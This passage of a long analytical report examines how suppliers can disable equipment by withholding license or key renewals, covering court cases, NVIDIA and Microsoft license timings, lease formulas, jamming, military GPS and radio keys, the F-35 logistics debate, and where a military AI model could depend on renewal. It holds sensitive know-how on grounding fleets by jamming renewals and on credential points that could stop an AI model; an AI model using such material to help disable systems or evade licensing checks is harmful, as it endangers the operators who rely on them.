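It is less clear whether they ever withheld codes from Mark Swearingen, the customer who sued. He had collected codes without trouble for years. In April 2009 he fell behind on payments for a third machine and learned that he would get no more codes until he caught up. During that period his machine shut down twice over a weekend, and production stopped until Monday. The judge thought that Swearingen had probably just failed to ask for a code before the weekend, when nobody was available to provide one, although the shutdowns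 look like the result of a refusal.

### Telling a refusal from a mistake

The same uncertainty would arise with the drones. When they all show an expired license on 1 June, the company may have refused to renew it, or an employee may have forgotten to. The army may have forgotten to ask for a renewal, or sent its request to an address that nobody reads. Enemy jamming may have blocked a new license on its way to the front. The army couldn't tell from the expired license which of these had happened, and the expiry itself wouldn't be suspicious, because the army agreed to the date when it bought the drones.

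Active methods usually leave more evidence than withholding a renewal. A revocation notice carries the issuer's signature, and a hidden lock stays in the program, where others can examine it even if its purpose is disputed, as in the Newag case. When an issuer withholds a renewal, investigators have to look for evidence outside the disabled machine.

A request and a refusal would be the most direct proof that an issuer deliberately withheld a renewal. The California judge offered Swearingen another chance if he could state when he had asked for a code and which defendant had refused it. An army can prepare this kind of evidence by requesting renewals early through a channel that returns a signed receipt. The receipts would show that the army had not forgotten to ask, but the issuer could still stay silent or blame a broken signing machine.

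The issuer's own records could show whether somebody removed one customer from an automatic renewal list, and whether other customers received their licenses that day. A foreign army is unlikely to see those records without a leak, a spy or a court order, but it can ask other customers whether their licenses were renewed.

The issuer's response to a complaint can also help show whether an expiry was deliberate. Mozilla and Cisco hurried to repair their accidental expiries. A drone company that had carelessly let licenses expire would presumably sign new ones as soon as the army called, while a hostile company would find reasons to delay.

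An example with invented numbers shows how much such clues can change the odds. Suppose accidental lapses are 100 times as common as deliberate ones. The drone company has 40 customers, and licenses lapse only for the army whose government is in a quarrel with the company's own. An accident would hit that customer one time in 40, while a deliberate lapse would almost always hit it, so the odds fall from 100 to 1 in favor of an accident to 2.5 to 1. The army complains, and a day later it still has no licenses. If only one accidental lapse in 20 would take that long to repair, while nearly every deliberate one would, the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of a deliberate lapse.

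That might persuade a defense minister, but it leaves one chance in nine of accusing an innocent supplier. It also took a day, and the delay may have helped a hostile issuer. The calculation also assumes that the two clues are independent. They might not be, because a war that starts the quarrel could also disrupt the company's offices and slow an honest repair.

The supplier's intent is easier to judge in commercial disputes because the supplier usually wants something from the customer. Logisticon and the supplier of the medical imaging software both put their demands in writing, since a customer can't give in without knowing what the supplier wants. An issuer seeking a concession from an army would also have to make its demands known. An issuer that only wanted the army to lose could present the failure as a technical problem, apologize and promise to investigate.

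### When a supplier may disable software

Self-help is the legal term for a creditor enforcing its rights without going to court, as a lender does by taking back a car. Electronic self-help means doing this through software. American law has long let some creditors repossess goods or make equipment unusable after a default, if they do not breach the peace. As Gitter pointed out, that condition hardly restrains a software supplier, which can act without meeting anyone. Gitter wanted to limit electronic self-help to a few situations, because the harm can far exceed the debt and a customer may get no warning.

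Courts have relied heavily on what the customer had agreed to. In 1991 a federal court in Minnesota accepted a supplier's deactivation of software because the contract authorized it. An Oklahoma court had earlier issued an injunction against a supplier that used a disabling device without telling its client.

Gitter also contrasted disabling software, which takes a positive act, with a lawyer's right to keep a client's papers until the client pays. Gitter meant the contrast to show why suppliers could not claim the same right. An issuer that withholds renewal is closer to the lawyer, because both only keep back something they have not yet handed over.

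Virginia's law on software contracts makes a similar distinction. The Virginia Code's *Electronic regulation of performance* (2014) allows a supplier to include an "automatic restraint", such as a program that prevents use after the contract's stated duration. Stricter rules apply when a supplier takes "affirmative acts" to disable software because the customer broke the contract. Under the Code of Virginia, refusing to prevent an authorized restraint from operating is not such an act. A supplier that lets an agreed time limit run out is therefore in a stronger position than one that dials in to disable the software, as Logisticon did.

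The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* (2006) prohibits electronic self-help in mass-market sales and otherwise requires the customer to agree separately to the term that permits it. The model act on which Virginia based its law also requires 15 days' notice, according to Wiggin and Dana's *E-Commerce UCITA The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. That would give an army some time to work on the fourth condition, whereas a lapse under an agreed time limit requires no such notice.

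Declining to renew can expose the supplier to legal risk. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who knowingly transmits code and, by doing so, intentionally causes damage without authorization. The court in the medical imaging case held that mailing a disk could count as transmission, and the court in Gomar's case found no general exemption for disabling code in commercial disputes. Grosdidier advised suppliers to put the time limit and the conditions for using it in the contract.

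The California court reasoned similarly under state law. It held that Haas had not "accessed" Swearingen's machine, because the lock was built in at the factory. If a distributor had refused Swearingen a code in order to collect a debt, a purpose nobody had disclosed, the resulting stoppage would arguably still have been unlawful.

A time limit is harder to challenge in court when it does no harm. Gregory Turner, who owned a permanent license for debt collection software, received a key in April 2011 that expired on 31 May. The supplier sent another on 1 June, and Turner's access was never interrupted. He sued and lost (*Turner v. Hubbard Systems, Inc*, Justia, 2017).

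These rules govern disputes between parties under a court's authority. The medical imaging company got its reset disks because an American judge could give orders to an American supplier. If an army's supplier is abroad and following instructions from the supplier's government, the army might win the same argument and still have no license on 1 June.

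## How license length sets the speed of disablement

An issuer that stops renewing licenses has to wait for the existing ones to run out. With 90-day licenses, the drone company's refusal in April grounded no drones until June. Shorter licenses would have grounded them sooner, but would also have let an accidental communications failure ground them sooner. How much reliability the system loses in exchange for faster disablement depends on how long a license lasts, how often the system renews it and how long a grace period the maker allows after expiry.

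### From request to stop

NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, sells software that divides one graphics chip (GPU) among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. Many AI programs use these chips through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes how the license works:

1. The virtual machine starts with its GPU at full capability and asks a license server for a license.

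2. The server lends it one from a pool that the customer has bought. The license lasts 24 hours by default, and the customer can choose any period from ten minutes to a week.

3. The machine renews the license while it runs. NVIDIA tested its license servers with renewals at 15% of the license period, which would be every 3 hours 36 minutes for a 24-hour license.

4. If the server does not answer, the machine keeps trying. In one sample log, a machine that cannot reach its server at startup tries again every 12 to 18 seconds and gets a license within seconds of contact returning.

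5. A machine without a license slows down 20 minutes after startup. Its display drops to 15 frames per second, and CUDA programs run less well.

6. At 24 hours the display drops to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working, which also stops any AI model that needs it.

7. When the machine gets a license, full capability returns, although some programs may need a restart.

The 20 minutes and the 24 hours are grace periods for a machine that has never had a license. NVIDIA counts both from startup, so if a machine has been running for a week when its license expires, both may already have passed.

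The license server's own license can last much longer. A customer can use a server that NVIDIA hosts or install one on its own premises with no connection to NVIDIA. The customer installs a license file on the on-site server by hand, and in recent versions that file is valid for three years after download. If NVIDIA refused to renew, a machine using the hosted server could lose its license within a day, while one using an on-site server might run for almost three more years. Whoever runs the on-site server, however, could still cut off that machine within a day.

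These are timings for offices and data centers. NVIDIA states that its products are not designed or warranted for military equipment.

### Two hours or a year for the same AI software

Microsoft sells some of its AI services, such as speech recognition, translation and document reading, as containers, packages of software that customers run on their own computers. Ordinary containers must stay connected so that Microsoft can bill for their use. According to Microsoft's *Install and run containers*, a document-reading container reports its usage every 10 to 15 minutes and stops answering requests if ten attempts in a row fail. It therefore keeps working for between one and a half and two and a half hours after it loses contact, and starts again when contact returns.

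Microsoft offers a "disconnected" version for places without an internet connection. *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* explains that the software is the same except that it needs a license file, which the customer downloads while online. The file has an expiration date, after which it is "invalid to run the container". It is also the key that decrypts parts of the software, so a customer who installs a new version may need a new file before the old one expires.

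Microsoft reviews each application for this version and accepts only strategic customers or partners that have a good reason to work offline. Trial licenses last one month, and Microsoft allows two renewals. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Microsoft employee navba-MSFT (2024) told a customer that an annual license is necessary after those three months. The full license file therefore probably lasts about a year, although the annual period in Microsoft's terms is a billing period and the file could expire on a different date.

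The same AI software can keep running without contact for about two hours or about a year, depending on the customer's license. Other products fall in between. GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period* describes licenses that last 21 days by default, which the customer can change to anything from 7 to 54 days.

### Leases

In computer science, a *lease* is a permission that expires unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced the idea in *Leases* to solve a problem with shared files. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server to save time. Before anyone could change a file, the server had to get permission from the workstations that held copies, because those copies would become out of date. If one of the workstations had crashed or lost its connection, the server might wait forever for an answer.

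A lease limits how long a server must wait for a workstation's response before allowing a change to data the workstation has copied. The workstation may use its copy only until the lease expires. If it doesn't respond, the server waits for the expiry and then allows the change, because the workstation will have stopped using the old copy. The server can thus make a distant machine stop doing something without being able to reach it, as an issuer does by withholding renewal.

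In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton favored short leases because a crash then causes only a short delay. Leases of about ten seconds worked efficiently in their tests. Workstations on an office network can renew that often, but a military unit may be out of contact for days. The method also relies on machines following the rules, except when they crash or stop responding. An army that wants to keep flying its drones after being refused a renewal has a strong reason to break those rules, so the formulas below apply only while the license check has not been bypassed.

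Commercial licensing uses the same mechanism. Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation* compares the renewal of Windows licenses in large organizations to the way networks lease addresses to computers. According to Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*, a server on the organization's own network activates each computer for 180 days, and the computer tries to renew every seven days. Each successful renewal restarts the 180 days.

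### How long a cut-off unit keeps working

Let T be the license term, r the time between renewals and g the grace period. Suppose each renewal starts a full new term, as in Windows, and a unit loses contact at a random moment.

If the unit renewed just before it lost contact, it has the whole term and the grace period left, or T + g. If it was just about to renew, it has used r of its term and has T − r + g left. Every value between these two is equally likely, so the average time left is T − r/2 + g. The result is the same whether the issuer refused to renew or somebody cut a cable.

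A Windows computer with a 180-day activation period and renewals every 7 days has between 173 and 180 days left before its activation expires. An NVIDIA machine with a 24-hour license and renewals every 3 hours 36 minutes has between 20 hours 24 minutes and 24 hours left.

The lower figure, T − r + g, is also the outage tolerance, the longest loss of contact that stops no unit. An issuer therefore cannot make a refusal take effect sooner without also shortening the outage its units can survive. If an army requires its drones to survive 20 days without contact, a refusal can't ground any of them in less than 20 days. A fleet that the issuer can ground entirely within a week cannot reliably survive a week without contact.

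A unit that fails to renew on schedule keeps running for T − r + g, which is also the warning time for an owner who watches for failed renewals. The owner can use that time to complain, find a replacement or remove the license check.

More frequent renewal makes the trade-off less severe. A 24-hour license gives an outage tolerance of 12 hours if units renew every 12 hours, and 23 hours if they renew every hour. In both cases, the last unit stops after 24 hours. The tolerance can approach T + g but never exceed it.

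More frequent renewal reduces the number of machines a license server can support. NVIDIA's sizing formula calculates this number by multiplying the clients a server can handle per second by the seconds between renewals. A small server that handles five clients a second can support about 32,000 machines with 12-hour licenses, each renewing every 1.8 hours, but it could support only 450 if the licenses lasted ten minutes and machines renewed every 90 seconds. In the field, each renewal by radio is also a transmission that an enemy might detect.

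Some licenses, such as the Haas machine tool codes or licenses measured in computation, run out with use, so a busy machine exhausts them sooner.

### Three cases

The following cases have no grace period. The last column assumes that losses of contact last five days on average.

| Term (T) | Time between renewals (r) | First unit stops (also the outage tolerance) | Average unit stops | Last unit stops | Chance that a loss of contact outlasts the tolerance |
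|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours | 90% |
| 30 days | 10 days | 20 days | 25 days | 30 days | 1.8% |
| 365 days | 335 days | 30 days | 197.5 days | 365 days | 0.25% |

The 24-hour license disables units fastest, but every unit still works for at least 12 hours after the issuer stops renewing licenses, which might be too slow to stop a coup.

The 365-day license is a poor design for both the issuer and the army. It lasts 12 times as long as the 30-day license, but its outage tolerance is only 10 days longer because units renew just once every 11 months. The issuer may also have to wait a year for the last unit to stop. If units renewed every 10 days instead, the army would have an outage tolerance of 355 days.

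### The risk of stopping by accident

The percentages in the table use an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times. It implies that a loss of contact that has already lasted a week is no more likely to end tomorrow than one that began this morning. If the average is m days, the chance that a loss of contact lasts longer than x days is e^(−x/m), where e is about 2.718. With m = 5, this gives:

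- e^(−0.5/5) = e^(−0.1), or about 90%, for the 24-hour license
- e^(−20/5) = e^(−4), or about 1.8%, for the 30-day license
- e^(−30/5) = e^(−6), or about 0.25%, for the 365-day license

These are the chances that a loss of contact lasts long enough to stop a unit with the worst possible timing, but most units will have renewed more recently. Averaged over all timings, the chance that a loss of contact stops a unit is 86% for the 24-hour license, 0.8% for the 30-day license and about 1 in 27,000 for the 365-day license.

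But an army will lose contact more than once. If it does so six times a year, at least one of those outages is almost certain to outlast the tolerance of the 24-hour license. The chance is about 10% for the 30-day license and 1.5% for the 365-day license.

A 24-hour license would be useless to an army with communications this bad, but it may suit a data center. If communication outages last an hour on average, each has about a six-in-a-million chance of outlasting the 12-hour tolerance.

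Under the same formula, if outages average five days, cutting the risk to a tenth requires 11.5 more days of outage tolerance, so the issuer has to wait that much longer for the first unit to stop.

All these figures rest on several assumptions:

- Losses of contact begin at times unrelated to the renewal schedule, and the length of one says nothing about the length of the next.
- Units renew as soon as contact returns, and the issuer is always willing to sign.
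- Nobody delivers licenses by another route in the meantime.
- The exponential distribution is about right for very long losses of contact.

The last assumption matters a lot. Suppose 95% of losses last one day and 5% last 81 days. The average is still five days, but 5% of losses now outlast both the 20-day and 30-day tolerances, which is 20 times the risk in the table for the 365-day license.

### Jamming

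Enemy jamming breaks most of these assumptions. The enemy chooses when the loss of contact begins and can keep it going until the licenses expire. The loss probably affects many units together, and it comes during the fighting, when the army most needs them. The 1.8% for the 30-day license is the risk of accidental disablement in peacetime, and it is of very little use for estimating the risk in a war.

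With the 24-hour license, an enemy that blocks every renewal can stop every unit within a day, even if the supplier is loyal. With the 30-day license, the first unit stops after 20 days and the last after 30.

The jamming also has to be almost continuous, because one successful renewal gives a unit a full new term. In NVIDIA's tests, a small license server took 50 seconds to handle 1,000 clients that arrived within 20 seconds. NVIDIA calls these times illustrative, and a military radio link would probably be slower than a data center's network. Still, a gap of a few minutes in three weeks of jamming could be long enough for a large part of a fleet to renew.

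An army can also avoid the jammed link by sending new licenses to the front by courier, or by putting a license server close to the units so that renewals cross only a short link that is harder to jam. The server needs a supply of licenses that lasts through the jamming, and an enemy who captures it together with some drones may be able to keep the drones flying until that supply runs out.

### Staggered and shared dates

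The formulas describe individual units. What happens to a fleet depends on whether its licenses expire on different dates or all on the same date.

Suppose the army's 200 drones have 30-day licenses and renew every 10 days, with 20 drones renewing each day. The company stops renewing on day 0. All 200 drones keep working for 20 days. After that, the army loses 20 drones a day, so 100 are left on day 25 and none on day 30. In general, a staggered fleet works at full strength for T − r + g and then declines to zero over a period r.

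If all 200 drones renew on the same day, they also stop on the same day, between 20 and 30 days after the company decides to refuse, depending on when in the renewal cycle it decides. If the company can wait until the next renewal day to refuse, the whole fleet stops exactly 20 days after that day. SoftBank's switches in 2018 were an extreme case of a shared expiry date.

For accidents, the average loss is the same under either arrangement, but the worst case is much worse with a shared date. If the army loses contact for 22 days, staggered dates stop 40 of the 200 drones, while a shared date has a 20% chance of stopping all 200 and an 80% chance of stopping none. A commander would usually rather lose 40 drones for certain than risk losing all of them, so staggering is safer for the army.

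Staggering the renewal days also makes it harder to ground the fleet by jamming. An enemy who knows a shared renewal day can start jamming just before it and ground the whole fleet in 20 days. Against a staggered fleet, 20 days of jamming would not yet have grounded any drones, and grounding them all would take another 10 days.

A supplier may create a shared expiry date simply to make billing easier. According to Microsoft's main page on disconnected containers, the commitment covers a calendar year and ends at midnight UTC on the last day, but according to its FAQ, Microsoft charges annually from the day the customer set up the service. If license files followed the first rule, every customer's would expire at the same midnight, while under the second they would expire on dates spread through the year.

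### Why clocks matter

The formulas assume accurate clocks. If a unit's clock runs fast, its outage tolerance is shorter than calculated. Gray and Cheriton's leases relied on closely matched clocks, because a workstation with a slow clock might keep using its copy after the lease had expired on the server.

An error matters more when the term is shorter. Five seconds is half of a ten-second lease, while an hour barely changes a 30-day license.

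A clock mismatch can also block renewal, however long the license lasts, even when the connection works and the issuer is willing to renew. NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026) explains that a request fails if the clocks of the machine and the license server differ by more than 10 minutes. NVIDIA intends this as protection against tampering and lists it as "not a bug", though a common cause is that one of the two computers fails to adjust its clock when daylight saving time begins or ends.

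A clock that gains or loses two seconds a day takes 300 days to drift by 10 minutes, so ordinary drift would rarely cause this failure in a unit that corrects its clock from time to time. Jamming could make the failure more likely if the unit gets the time from satellite signals or over the same network that delivers its licenses. After a long period without contact, the unit might need to correct its clock before it could renew its license.

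## Military equipment that already needs keys or data renewed

Armed forces have used equipment with expiring credentials for decades. Military satellite navigation, secure radios and the systems that identify friendly aircraft all need new encryption keys from time to time. The F-35 fighter also needs a steady supply of data and parts, most of which the United States controls.

An encryption key is harder to get around than the drone license in the earlier example, which an engineer could defeat by removing the check. A radio needs the current key, a secret number, to turn the signal back into speech, and no change to its software will supply that number.

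### Keys for military GPS

GPS satellites broadcast a civilian signal, which any phone can use, and encrypted signals for the United States and its allies. The encrypted signals are hard for an enemy to fake. As an early National Academies study explained, encryption also lets American forces jam the civilian signal over a battlefield while still using the encrypted ones.

*Tamper-Proof GPS Receivers Installed* reports that a military GPS receiver needs a key from the US National Security Agency to read the encrypted signal. Soldiers can load the key by cable from a handheld device. The older "red" keys were classified and came on paper tape, which a manager at a receiver manufacturer told FlightGlobal was "very expensive" to distribute. The Pentagon required receivers delivered after 1 October 2002 to contain a module that also accepts unclassified "black" keys, which can be sent electronically.

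GPS satellites may also deliver keys. *GPS As a Key Distribution Platform* (Schneier, 2026) describes research by Steven Murdoch, who found that all 31 operational satellites had transmitted the same unusual marker within a few hours on 26 May 2011. Changes in the broadcasts matched the dates in a presentation about the military's introduction of remote rekeying. Murdoch concluded that GPS had probably been broadcasting key material for nearly 20 years. The matching dates are good evidence, but they don't show what the messages contain.

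Little is public about how long a GPS key lasts. On the PLGR, an older American handheld receiver, the user enters the mission's length to limit how many keys the receiver stores, so each of those keys presumably covers only part of a long mission. The PLGR also accepts another type of key, and the user can load the next key of that type before the current one expires.

A GPS receiver without a current key can usually fall back on the civilian signal. In about 2011 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recommended "emphasizing/enforcing" the use of keyed receivers because they worked better under jamming. That advice would have been pointless if receivers had stopped working without keys, so some troops were probably using them without keys. An expired key therefore makes little difference to a unit when nobody is interfering with GPS, but under heavy jamming the unit might lose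 its position altogether.

### Keys for identifying aircraft and for radios

When an air defense crew sees an unknown aircraft on radar, it can use identification friend or foe (IFF) to send a coded radio challenge, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Mode 5, the current military version, encrypts both the challenge and the answer so that an enemy cannot produce a valid reply. An aircraft with an expired key can still fly and fire its weapons, but its own side may mistake it for an enemy. A commander could ground it, or send it along an agreed route and identify it by voice.

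Under the older Mode 4, the codes changed daily, and an aircraft carried two days' codes so the pilot could switch over in flight. Less is public about Mode 5. The test office examined the security of the F-35's Mode 5 equipment in late 2021 and early 2022, but the public copy of DOT&E (2024) omits the results.

Two secure radios can communicate if they hold the same key. For American forces, the NSA produces keys or sets the rules for producing them, and an officer or office known as the controlling authority decides who receives each key and when it changes. A key may last a day, a week or longer. A radio with an expired key drops out of the secure network, although many radios can still transmit unencrypted speech that the enemy can hear. A unit that loses the key for a data link, such as the Link 16 network that aircraft and ships use to share radar tracks, no longer sees the shared picture.

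Radio keys do not usually need an issuer's signature, because the radios only have to hold the same number. An army that can generate keys and load them into its own radios can therefore keep using them if a foreign supplier withholds keys, though the supplier can still exclude it from networks that use the supplier's keys. The army cannot generate its own keys for GPS, because the American satellites would have to use them too.

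### How armies avoid locking out their own troops

Armies have several ways to stop an expiring key from cutting off a patrol that is out of contact. They can load keys for several periods before the patrol leaves, or issue the next key before the current one expires, as with the two days of Mode 4 codes. In an emergency, the controlling authority can extend the life of an old key. This is easy on radios that don't check the date, but every unit on the network has to know about the extension, because a unit that switches on schedule can no longer talk to those still using the old key.

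Units can also distribute keys locally. A soldier can carry a loading device from vehicle to vehicle, or a control station can send a new key by radio, encrypted with a key that the receiving radios already hold. These measures help units keep operating through an outage, and they give an ally some protection against a supplier that stops issuing keys.

Storing keys in advance makes the capture of equipment more harmful. If a radio holds daily keys for 30 days, whoever captures it on the first day may be able to listen to the network for 30 days, compared with at most two days if it holds only two days of keys. It therefore makes sense for the PLGR to limit stored keys to the length of the mission. Soldiers can also erase the keys before capture if they have time, and tamper-resistant modules make the keys harder to extract.

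After the enemy captures a radio, the army can replace the keys in all its other radios, but it has to reach each one. A patrol that is out of contact won't receive the new keys and will drop off the network when the others switch. The commander must choose between leaving the captured radio on the network and cutting off the patrol.

### The F-35 and the 30-day figure

Lockheed Martin's F-35 depends on a logistics system called ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System). Squadrons use it to plan missions, order spare parts, record repairs and track how much life remains in critical components. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2016), a report from the US Congress's audit office, described a network in which each squadron's server sends data to a national server, which sends it to one main server for the whole program. Neither the main server nor the American national server had a backup, and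 GAO warned that a failure of either "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline".

The head of the F-35 program office, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, said there was "absolutely" no truth to the claim that losing ALIS could ground the fleet. According to Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35?* (2016), the Pentagon told GAO that the fleet should be able to operate without a connection for up to 30 days while maintainers tracked their work offline. A Lockheed Martin vice president said that a squadron could work independently and store its data for about 30 days before reconnecting to the national server.

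Fortune's *F-35 Glitches Could Ground Fleet* (2016) reported that Bogdan had said "at least" 30 days, making the figure a minimum, whereas the Pentagon had given it as a maximum. The limit seems to concern how long a squadron can store and manage its own records, and none of these statements describes a lock that stops the aircraft on day 31. General Ellen Pawlikowski, who ran the Air Force's materiel command, said, "I don't need ALIS to put fuel in the plane and fly it", but added that information about which parts needed replacing eventually had to reach the supply chain. In the program office's worst case, squadrons would keep records by hand, as they do for older jets.

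The records can still ground aircraft. AIN (2018) reported that the Marine Corps had suspended flights at its main training base in Yuma, Arizona, because ALIS was not tracking engine life properly. The aircraft could presumably have taken off, but nobody could be sure how much safe life their engines had left. A country at war might accept that risk, but it would not have that choice if the software prevented the engines from starting.

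The 30-day figure has had little public testing. According to The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War*, the test office wanted trials without ALIS "for extended periods of time". In August 2023 American testers switched off a squadron's unclassified ALIS server, and the unit maintained four F-35As for six flying days using only rugged laptops. It then needed three more days to update the records, DOT&E reported in 2024.

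The test was harder than losing contact with the United States alone, because the squadron also lost its local server. It was much easier in other ways, because the unit knew the date in advance and had time to prepare, and the test lasted far less than 30 days. Even so, the maintainers found Lockheed Martin's instructions for working offline incomplete. If catching up always took half as long as the time offline, a 30-day break would require 15 flying days to catch up, but one small test can't establish that ratio.

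The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with a cloud-based system called ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network). In early 2024 the new hardware was still running ALIS software, and DOT&E's fiscal 2025 assessment, *F-35 Lightning II*, still described moving that software to ODIN as future work. ODIN keeps the squadron, national and central levels, so it will still depend on a central server.

### Mission data that goes out of date

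Before a flight, the squadron loads the F-35 with mission data files, which contain models of enemy radars and other emitters. The aircraft uses these models to identify threats and plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that an American unit helps program and test the files for 11 countries, including Britain, Japan and Israel. The countries pay the full cost, but US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. TWZ quoted the defense journalist Bill Sweetman, who wrote that Britain had asked for its own laboratory and the United States had definitively refused in 2009.

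No public source gives the files an expiry date. An old file becomes less useful when the enemy moves its air defenses or introduces a new radar, so the enemy partly determines how quickly an air force cut off from updates loses its advantage. Last year's file might still be good if the enemy has changed nothing, but a file could become dangerous to rely on within days if the enemy changes its radar signals every week.

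The files can also be late when nobody is withholding them. DOT&E estimated in one report that the first validated files for a major software version would not be ready until June 2018, too late for planned tests and aircraft deliveries. In 2020 it found that the laboratory's new tools, needed to support aircraft in service, were already late.

Software updates matter less in the short term. The Pentagon released one version of the F-35's software in May 2022 and planned the next for March 2023, but had still not released it to the field by the end of September 2025. The jets kept flying with the old version. An ally that stopped receiving updates would miss improvements and fixes, but the missing updates alone would not ground its aircraft.

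### The kill switch debate

In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could also disable allied F-35s. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* reported that Canada's prime minister had ordered a review of the country's F-35 purchase and that Portugal's defense minister had expressed doubts. On 18 March the F-35 program office answered, "There is no kill switch", in a statement that appears in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. It added that agreements ensured that all operators could sustain and operate their aircraft.

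Allied officials had already said much the same. The Belgian chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, said, "We have no indication that this is possible." The Swiss defense department said that nobody could block the jets remotely and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defense. In the same statement, the department conceded that complete independence from foreign manufacturers was unrealistic.

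These denials are credible, and TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch either. But they concern only a command sent to the aircraft, which the United States would not need to disable a fleet. TWZ argued that a fleet without American parts, maintenance and data would soon become unusable, and that any jets still flying would be far less capable. Many of the sealed electronic units have to go back to designated facilities for repair. An air force could keep some jets flying for a while by stripping others for parts.

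Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the British think tank RUSI, agreed that the dependence was real but thought critics were focusing on the wrong problem, because a country that relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications, surveillance and munitions would have bigger problems than its F-35 data. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, responded to the fears by saying that the dependence is mutual, noting that the British arms company BAE Systems earned 42% of its revenue in the United States. That figure seems to weaken his argument, since a company that needs American sales gives Washington another source of leverage.

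In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, said on a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that a country could make the jet accept software from other sources. He also said that the F-35 would remain better than other fighters even without updates. Tuinman gave no details of how the jailbreak would be done, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) noted that outsiders cannot verify the claim. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, objected that jailbreaking the jet would not produce spare parts or the intelligence behind the mission data, and might prompt the United States to cut off both.

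Israel has come closest to independence. It negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. Israel could fly without the F-35 program's help but still wanted it in a war. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the program moved at "breakneck speed" to supply Israel's jets with new capabilities and spare parts, according to an American congressman quoted in *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say* (Losey, 2023).

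In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian air defense missiles, and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for. This shows that the United States will exclude an ally, but it gives no evidence of how long a fleet would last after a cutoff, because Turkey had no F-35s in service at home.

A partial cutoff could be hard to recognize. Only 24.6% of F-35s could perform all their missions at any given time in fiscal 2025, down from 38.1% in 2021, according to GAO figures in Chomsky, *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*. Parts were already short, so an ally whose deliveries slowed could not easily tell whether Washington had given it lower priority. Allies are also losing a source of information, because the Pentagon kept GAO's entire 2026 report on F-35 production and modernization from the public, for the first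 time in more than two decades of annual reviews. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) reports that a British minister confirmed the defense ministry had not seen the GAO report.

### Testing the cases against the four conditions

If the United States stopped supplying an ally that relied on it for all of these things, the four conditions for withheld renewal would apply as follows.

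| Supply | Expires while needed? | Does the equipment stop? | Is the owner unable to replace it? | Is the owner unable to get around it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military GPS key | Yes | Only the encrypted service; civilian GPS remains | Yes | Yes for the encrypted signal, but other navigation may do |
| IFF key | Yes | Only secure identification | Yes on American networks; perhaps not on its own | Partly, using agreed routes and voice contact |
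| Radio or data link key | Yes | The secure channel | Often no, if it can load its own keys | Partly, using other radios or unencrypted speech |
| F-35 logistics connection | No known expiry date; about 30 days offline | No, but maintenance worsens and the owner may ground jets | Yes for most users | Partly, using paper records, but not for parts |
| F-35 mission data | No fixed date; it becomes outdated | No, but the jet is easier to detect and shoot down | Yes for most users | No known quick way |

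No case clearly meets all four conditions for a whole weapon. The GPS key comes closest for a single function, because it expires and the ally can neither make another nor read the signal without it. The F-35 would probably decline the most over several months, even though it has no known credential whose expiry would stop it from flying. Withholding support from an F-35 fleet is therefore closer to ended support than to withheld renewal, but the fleet would decline much faster than simpler equipment would.

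### Who holds the keys

American troops have depended on the NSA for GPS keys for decades with little public controversy. The test office worried that soldiers might not use the keys enough, not that the NSA might refuse to issue them. The agency and the soldiers serve the same government, which has good reason to keep its receivers working.

Even a domestic supplier can cause trouble if it is a private company. US Air Force officials regret not buying the rights to the F-35's technical data, because not having them has slowed repairs. *Allvin* (Losey, 2025) reports that they promised not to repeat the mistake with the next fighter, the F-47.

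In October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, was losing its connection at speeds above about 160 kilometers an hour, which hampered drones that intercept Russian attack aircraft. *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that Ukrainian officials had begun negotiating with both SpaceX and the Pentagon. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, said that the US military and ultimately the president decided such limits, while President Trump denied ordering them. This was an active restriction rather than a lapsed credential, but Ukraine had the same difficulty finding out who had made the decision as an army with an expired license would.

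An army would probably accept an AI model that needed regular license renewals from its own defense ministry as readily as it accepts GPS keys. If a private company or another country had to sign the license, the army would have reason to ask whether the signer could disable the model, just as F-35 buyers have been asking since 2025 whether the United States could disable their jets.

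## Where a military AI system could depend on renewal

A soldier using an AI model relies on several layers of technology, and any of them could need a credential. A chip does the arithmetic. A key decrypts the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Software loads and runs the weights, perhaps after checking the file's signature. Certificates let the machine communicate with other units and headquarters. If the model runs in a data center, its users also need an account there.

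| Layer | What could run out | Who would renew it | What would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A signed allowance of computation | A regulator, in the published designs | All computation | Proposed |
| Key to the weights | Permission to receive the key | The model's supplier, or whoever runs the key service | The model, the next time it loads | On sale, to keep weights secret |
| Software that runs the model | A license | The software's maker, or the customer's own license server | The model, after hours or years | On sale |
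| Signature on the model file | The signing certificate | The model's supplier or the army | Loading, if the device checks today's date and fails closed | Checks exist; no public case of a military model stopping this way |
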